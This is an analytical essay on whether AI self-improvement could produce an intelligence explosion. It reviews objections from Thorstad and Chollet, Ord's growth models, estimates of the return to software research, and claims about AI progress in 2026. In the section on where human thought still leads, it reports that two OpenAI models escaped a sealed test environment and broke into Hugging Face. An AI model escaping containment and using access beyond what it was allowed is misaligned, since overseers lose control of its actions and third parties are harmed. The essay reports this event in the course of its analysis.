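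Computer chips are the most relevant case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the work, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. The steady doublings of Moore's law therefore depended on a growing research effort.

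The same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, a doubling every two years would have multiplied chip density about three million times, and the industry increased its research effort 18-fold to sustain that pace. Unlike human researchers, machine researchers could become more numerous as chips improve, because better chips would run more of them.

Thorstad accepts that machines would cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but he answers that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, a problem called fishing-out, whoever does the research. He is right, but when machines do the research, each discovery would also add researchers. Whether their number grows faster than new ideas become scarce depends on the size of the returns to research.

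The third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the acceleration. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single slow step can hold up the rest. This is a good argument against an explosion within days, but a weaker one against an explosion that takes years, because people and machines would work hardest on whichever step was slowest. Even a tenfold acceleration would be dramatic, since a decade of progress would take a year.

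The fourth objection is that resources and physical laws set limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times the width of an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits would eventually stop any growth, but the objection succeeds only if they do so soon after machines reach the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits far more thought per unit of energy than today's computers achieve. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them.

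Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers know how to increase. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best.

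The transistor example works against anyone who treats hardware as a measure of intelligence, as Kurzweil sometimes does. The survey is less conclusive, because two of its five measures were Elo ratings, which make exponential growth in the odds of winning look linear. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and they can name several, but they can't easily show that any is the right one.

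Thorstad then applies the objections to Bostrom, who expects progress to equal the design effort put into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposes that capability had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, systems became easier to improve as they advanced, and progress would keep accelerating once they helped with the work. But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, which suggests that chips became harder to improve. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's remaining reasons are either ordinary improvements, such as training on a larger library, or restatements of the hope that one clever insight will be enough.

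Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in an early version of his paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later word fits the evidence better. His objections show that nobody has established the proportionality thesis, and they make an explosion spanning many orders of magnitude look doubtful. They are much weaker against a shorter one that takes machines to ten or a hundred times human ability.

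### Whether a mind can outgrow its surroundings

Chollet made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay, arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system of body, tools, other people and culture. Children who grow up in the wild never develop normal human intelligence. A person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few problems to learn from. He inferred that improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt does not make a whole factory more productive. If a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, but they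 don't.

Yudkowsky replied that people all have the same kind of brain with small variations, so the most gifted person is poor evidence of what a different kind of mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket, for example, doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. This is a strong answer to the argument from IQ. Chollet is still right that a mind needs rich surroundings, but a new machine would have the Internet, existing software and the results of earlier research from its first day.

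Chollet's other argument is that no individual could create a mind greater than their own, and that doing so will take a whole civilisation. A superhuman AI would be one more individual, so it could not build its superior alone either. Yudkowsky answered that a single system can beat a civilisation at something the civilisation has worked hard on, as AlphaGo Zero did when it overtook in three days everything that human players had learned about Go over many centuries.

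Go is close to the best possible case for Yudkowsky because a computer can score a game instantly. AI researchers have to train a new system before they can see how good it is, which takes weeks or months for the largest systems.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models the effect of slow tests. An agent picks and tests one hypothesis at a time, and its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of a random one. Suppose a tenth of the hypotheses are useful. A perfect agent, with an intelligence of 1, succeeds every time. An agent with an intelligence of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, because it picks the best hypothesis in a tenth of cases and a useful one by luck in a tenth of the rest. The perfect agent is therefore about five times as fast. As useful hypotheses become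 rarer, its advantage rises towards a limit of ten, the ratio of the two intelligences.

The length of each test mattered more in Luuk's simulations. The perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

The cap on the advantage follows from Luuk's definition, under which intelligence cannot exceed 1 and only selects among hypotheses already proposed. A cleverer researcher might also invent a faster test or think of a new hypothesis. The point about waiting does not depend on those assumptions and is more convincing. Luuk accepts that it is weakest for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

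### Science as a self-improving system

In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement real, but said that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example was science, which has been improving itself for centuries because its results provide better instruments and methods for further science. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that progress has been linear despite an exponentially growing number of scientists and engineers. In 2017, he wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

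Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Each new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning, while a machine could copy what another machine knows. He rejected Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, pointing out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks.

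The economy is a good counterexample to that claim, but it doesn't help the case for an explosion. It has fed its output back into further production for centuries, and in modern times it has usually grown by a few per cent a year. Chollet's evidence has a weakness too, since scientific progress has no agreed unit. Judges who compare two half-centuries by their few greatest discoveries will probably rate them about equal, however much lesser work was done.

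Chollet also wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but this seems wrong. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who could not do physical experiments any faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, since the researchers would often be waiting for computers. By that guess, they would still make fifty years of progress in one year, even with a large bottleneck outside their brains.

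### One system or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about where the gains would occur. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build a system whose improvements fed back into itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not catch up. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms would sell to and copy from one another. The whole economy might then grow much faster, as it did after the industrial revolution, without any one system getting far ahead.

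In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether there is one agent or a hundred, as long as together they pursue a consistent goal. That may be true of what they could do to the world, but the speed of growth depends partly on whether improvements stay inside one system or rely on slower suppliers, customers and rivals.

Hanson's view also makes the moment of parity less important. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI research worldwide. A machine that does the job exactly as well as one of them adds 0.001 per cent to the workforce, and it would take 100,000 copies to double it. The important date is then when enough hardware exists to run the copies, which might be years after parity. On Yudkowsky's view one system could be enough, but it would have to find improvements that the whole field had missed, so it would need to be better than human researchers.

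### What a tie would contribute

A machine at parity with humans satisfies Chalmers's equivalence premise by definition, but how much it would add to AI research depends on which humans it matches. An average person cannot design an AI system, so a machine that only equalled an average person would add almost nothing. A machine equal to the best AI researchers would add more, though it would still fall short of Good's premise.

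The difference is that machines can be copied. Chalmers mentions that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, which is separate from an intelligence explosion. Even if each were no better than the best human researcher, together they might improve the hardware and software enough to run more copies, which would make further improvements. Once machines matched human researchers, this cycle would no longer depend on slow-growing human labour, and Good's far superior machine might be its result instead of its starting point.

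Parity leaves two premises open, extension and amplification. Extension is fairly safe, because if a system reaches the human level by learning, engineers will very probably be able to train a better one, at least for work they can check automatically. Amplification, which remains unproved, requires a larger or cleverer research workforce to make improvements large enough to produce the next increase in its size or ability, generation after generation, while the problems get harder and the tests take time. Good did not argue for this premise, and Chalmers supported it with a single example. Bloom and colleagues found that, for chips, each doubling has required more effort than the one before.

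## When self-improvement produces a singularity in the mathematical sense

Machine researchers could overcome the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured if their numbers or abilities grew fast enough. Economists usually describe this kind of feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets the shape of the curve, because each doubling of A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r.

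| r | Effect on the rate of progress when A doubles | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Linear |
| ½ | Multiplies it by 1.4 | Quadratic |
| 1 | Doubles it | Exponential |
| 2 | Quadruples it | Finite-time singularity |

Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. If r is any higher, even 1.001, A tends to infinity at a finite time. The curve 1/(10 − t), which reached ten times the human level within eleven months of parity, is the solution for r = 2 and k = 1 when A starts at 0.1.

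Sandberg found that few people expect capability to become infinite. The equation would stop matching reality before the singularity, but Ord notes that it could still describe a very large rise in capability.

### More researchers, not cleverer ones

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

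- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for people getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 74 per cent.
- β, which is above 0, is the fishing-out effect. The larger it is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than an exponential. The result changes once AI can do the research as well as people can. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of machine researchers that one unit of computing power can run, and let C be the amount of computing power. The research workforce is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

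dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If λ is 0.8, the growth rate rises by 23 per cent with every doubling when β is 0.5 and falls by 19 per cent when β is 1.1.

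Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. The machines become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, like the growing population of artificial researchers that Solomonoff discussed, but each can remain only as capable as a human researcher. Progress can therefore surge without minds superior to ours. Ord regards the model as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

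Parity in AI research is a real threshold in this model because machines can then supply all the labour. This supports the parity criterion better than the arguments Vinge and Kurzweil gave. But parity leads to a runaway if λ exceeds β and to a slowdown if it doesn't, and reaching parity does not determine which is larger.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a power of A, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is not true of other formulas. Suppose that the rate of progress is some function f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

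t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity. If it is infinite, capability never reaches a vertical line, however steeply it climbs.

One formula with an infinite total is f(A) = A × log(A). It could apply if machine researchers learned from one another, so that each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of their population. A then grows double-exponentially. For example, if A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years A is still finite, at 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

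Kurzweil preferred this formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Growth rates can keep rising without producing a singularity. If capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continues, growth is faster than any exponential but has no singularity.

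Only a narrow range of smooth curves grow this way. Even a weak fishing-out effect would slow A × log(A) to less than exponential growth. This kind of growth becomes far more likely once the model includes how long each round of improvement lasts.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system cannot help with research until it exists. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but in AI research the steps can last months.

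If every round takes the same time, there can be no singularity. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity requires when the length of the rounds can change:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
2. Capability grows without bound over those rounds.

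Each condition is necessary, and no surplus on one makes up for a shortfall on the other.

| Length of round n, in years | Gain in round n | Time for all rounds | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability squares | Infinite | No |
| 1/n | Capability squares | Infinite | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | 1/n | About 100.6 years | Yes |
| 1/2^n | 1 | 1 year | Yes |
| 1/2^n | 1/2^n | 1 year | No, because the gains add up to only 1 |

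The second and third rows show that the size of the gains matters little. Rounds that last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up to an unlimited total, although it takes more than 12,000 of them to reach ten years. There is therefore no singularity, even if capability squares each round. Rounds that shrink only slightly faster do produce one, even though the gains dwindle towards zero.

A shrinking doubling time can therefore wrongly suggest a singularity. In the first row, the number of doublings per yearly round itself doubles each round, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero. There is no singularity, however, because the generation time stays at one year.

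### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that satisfies both conditions. In it, computing speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then after another six months, and so on. These intervals, the same as in the South China Morning Post article, add up to four years. They halve each time because AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling makes those AIs think twice as fast.

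Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to change its equipment.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | No value | 512 |
| 6 | No value | 8,192 |

The two paths are identical until three months before the singularity. With the minimum, speed doubles only five times by year 4, a factor of 32. It then grows sixteenfold each year, which is extremely fast but still steady exponential growth.

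Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the generation times still add up to a finite total. If they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite. But his version also requires generations to become arbitrarily short.

Ord thinks this highly unlikely. A successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades to design, and developing a better way to train a large model takes months. Software that organises how a model works through a task can change in seconds, but if the model stays the same, these quick improvements will probably soon run out. He suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced people and shortened each round, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then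 level off.

### The return to software research

Acceleration still depends on the larger workforce outweighing the greater difficulty. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) looks for evidence on this in the history of software. It assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the stock of hardware is fixed, so only better software can sustain the growth.

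In one illustration, machines each write one research paper a month. At first there is one machine, and doubling its efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same hardware can then run two machines, and four after the next doubling. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take only 1.5 and 1.125 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but if the second pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months, which produces a singularity.

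Eth and Davidson measure the return to research by the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They also call this number r, although it differs from the exponent in the growth equation. In Jones's terms, the return is λ/β and the exponent is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the return is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3. The return exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, so either can mark the boundary.

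The research group Epoch AI had estimated the return in several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field because it uses the same kind of neural network as today's leading systems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for improvements missing from the data, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the software in these studies improved while researchers had growing computing power for experiments. Given their assumptions, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent.

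That is a reasonable reading of weak evidence. The final range includes 1, and the adjustments are as large as the effect they are meant to measure. Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled the process in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, so the second does not independently support the first.

Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly progress they saw from software and hardware together.

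They also discuss how long it takes to train a new system. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. This satisfies the Zeno condition in theory. But developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for improving the systems, and Ord expects the runs to reach a minimum length anyway.

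### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI research needs computing power both to run machine researchers and to test ideas. If researchers can make up for a shortage with smaller or better-designed experiments, a growing workforce can keep speeding up progress. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will mostly be waiting for computing power.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for a singularity depends on which case applies. If computing power and labour are substitutes, the condition is still that λ exceeds β.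 If they are complements, β would have to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so the firms' choices should show how willing they were to use more of it in place of staff. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

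Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

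Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training. They warn that this assumption, which fixes the number of large experiments, could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but a discrepancy this large gives little reason to believe it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the earlier findings inconclusive.

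The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative enough. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them on the same hardware. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But better software also makes the best models more capable, and if experiments have to use models of similar capability, each one will need as much computing power as before.

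### A test of whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues set a lower bar than a singularity. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their main calculation, published in September 2026, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It combines three quantities:

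- The return to research. Software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so they take the return to be 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The effect of capability on research. This is the least certain of the three, so they work out how large it would have to be.

If each extra point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, 4.5 extra points double the effective research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

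Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon do so.

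The true figure may well be lower than 9 per cent, because they consider the staff's estimate very likely too high and because faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average. If the benefit per point had risen steadily from zero over the 16 points, the benefit from the latest points would be about twice the average, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual figure. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. Their calculation is useful mainly because it identifies what AI companies would need to measure, though the companies have published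 very little of this data.

A self-sustaining loop might not stay self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of a system than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. The whole system becomes about twice as efficient, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process.

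The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the result but slowly at the less well-defined work that makes up most of the economy. In that case, a singularity in software efficiency would not be a singularity in general intelligence.

All these calculations leave out growth in hardware. More capable AI earns more money, which its developers can spend on chips and data. This loop is slower than one that runs only through software, but it makes acceleration more likely, and in principle it could sustain acceleration by itself.

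### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

Better data would help show whether progress is accelerating, but could not confirm that it is heading for a singularity. As Ord explains, that depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen. Slow growth can give way to much faster growth later, and the reverse can also happen.

A rule with an exponent r of 1.1 produces a singularity. Over a thousandfold gain, it looks almost the same as a rule under which the growth rate rises by a third of its starting value for every tenfold gain, which gives double-exponential growth without a singularity.

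| Capability | Growth rate, first rule | Growth rate, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The rates never differ by more than about 6 per cent, and measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that. If growth starts at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously, capability reaches 1,000 after about five years under either rule. Five years later it is infinite under the first rule and nearly six billion under the second.

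World population shows that even a very long record of growth can be a poor guide to future growth. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with r = 2. The pattern broke down within a few decades of the 1960 model in which population became infinite in 2026.

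Ord accepts a return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 as limited evidence against one. He also recommends tracking generation times, and suggests that regulators could require the leading companies to report them. This would be a good test, because a singularity is impossible if generations stop getting shorter.

### Ceilings

Capability could also reach a limit. The simplest model of this adds a second term to the equation for exponential growth, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the highest level A can reach. If K is a million, the second term reduces growth by a millionth when A is 1, which is too little to notice, and by half when A is half a million.

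Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a limit well below what physics allows, and machines may lack the data to learn some skills. Any of these could stop an explosion long before it reached the greatest possible intelligence.

A fixed amount of computing power could itself limit self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many software improvements help mainly in very large models. In the extreme case, the computing power available for training sets a limit beyond which better software adds nothing until someone builds more hardware.

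There is some reason to think the limits are well above the human level. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30, while developers in 2025 were using almost 10²⁶ to train the largest AI systems. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but on these figures machines could become about a hundred times more efficient at learning before they matched people.

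A technological singularity doesn't require a mathematical one. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up could make AI research dangerously fast even if it left the shape of the growth curve unchanged.

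## Where human thought still leads in 2026, and where it does not

People who say the singularity has begun mean different things by it. In February 2025, Elon Musk posted on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he uses the word for the point when AI surpasses human intelligence, which is slightly stricter than the parity criterion.

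In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". He described a gradual change in which each new ability amazes people and then becomes routine. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he accepted that it differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also wrote that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, an observation Kelly had already used to argue that the singularity never arrives. The observation does not support Altman's claim, because a curve that looks the same from every point has no point that could be the event horizon.

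In July 2026 Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News took him to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an objection from Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, who would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI's models were working on a task people had given them, and the company could still shut them down. The parity criterion does not require the independence Jackson is asking for.

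Musk's later declarations are a poor guide to the date of the singularity. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that in February 2026 Musk saw a website where AI systems exchange messages as the beginning of the singularity. In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." On 22 November he announced that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher claimed a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence.

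In their reply to Altman, Riemer and Peter use Vinge's meaning of "singularity" and argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's internal settings stop changing when training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. A better model requires another training run, with data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

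This is a good argument against a single machine that grows cleverer as it works. It is weaker against recursive self-improvement across generations, where each model stays fixed but helps to build the next. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and improve the software around them, but discount this because people still start and direct the process. Altman counts the same activity as an early form of recursive self-improvement. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what the term means.

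### Speed and total output

Machines lead most clearly in speed and total output, two of the five readings of "outpace". *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) mentions a historian who used an OpenAI model to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

Many copies of an AI system can also work on one problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026).

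OpenAI's own staff use agents on a large scale. *Research acceleration* (2026), an update the company published in November, values the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, 62 per cent more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. At October's rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year of 250 days. These figures are based on list prices, so OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower.

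OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If output were proportional to team size, a team that lost 40 per cent of its staff would need to be about 1.7 times as productive per person to match its previous output. The answers therefore suggest that the agents help a great deal but are well short of replacing the team. Both questions were hypothetical.

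### Mathematical proofs and mathematical ideas

Judged by its best work, AI has come furthest in mathematics. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The problems in that tier have answers that a computer can check. AI systems have since moved on to questions that nobody had answered.

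In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts that claim advances in many fields of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher whose claim Musk welcomed, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. That same week, according to Bauschard, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory.

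The companies and their staff made all these announcements, and mathematicians need time to check them. Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician and a sceptic about superintelligence, accepts that many of the October results are correct. But he denies that they make AI a better mathematician than people, because he thinks the main purpose of mathematics is to discover concepts and understand how they connect.

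His example is the equation of the fifth degree. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve such equations. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations have such a formula. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. A machine that produced only proofs like Abel's could answer every question people asked without leading in ideas.

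Klainerman finds the Navier–Stokes result impressive but not very illuminating. The flows the AI constructed are complicated and probably unstable, and they do not resemble real fluids. He would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to build such a solution by hand. Some ideas behind recent AI results came from people. Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI to develop a research programme with Alpöge, credits the programme's ideas to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

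Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. He points out that engineers train AI by scoring its attempts, and asks what score could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

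That question is a weaker objection than it seems, because training on one kind of problem can lead to abilities that the training never measured. Evolution didn't select Einstein's ancestors for their skill at physics, yet it produced a brain that could find the theory. Klainerman's case is stronger when it comes to the present. In the published successes, AI has mostly answered questions that mathematicians had already posed, often by combining existing methods. AI may now lead at settling hard, well-defined questions, but people still lead at deciding which questions and concepts are worth pursuing.

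### Unfamiliar puzzles, judgment and driving

A machine that leads in mathematics may still trail people elsewhere, and the size of the gap can depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it twice, each time with a different harness, the program that passes each puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that had OpenAI-designed features for managing what information stays available to the model.

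People are well ahead of the machine on the lower score and nearly level with it on the higher one. The foundation considers the lower score fair for comparing models, since all of them can use the same harness. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who may also take notes and organise their work. But if engineers supply the method of organising the work, part of the skill is theirs, which was Chollet's objection to treating Deep Blue's chess as intelligence.

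People have a clearer lead where success depends on judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

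METR's staff are demanding judges of that first task because they design evaluations for a living. The comparison is still relevant, since an AI that took over AI research would have to satisfy specialists like them. The results also fit the way developers train these systems, because automatic feedback is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction, where the answer may take years to appear.

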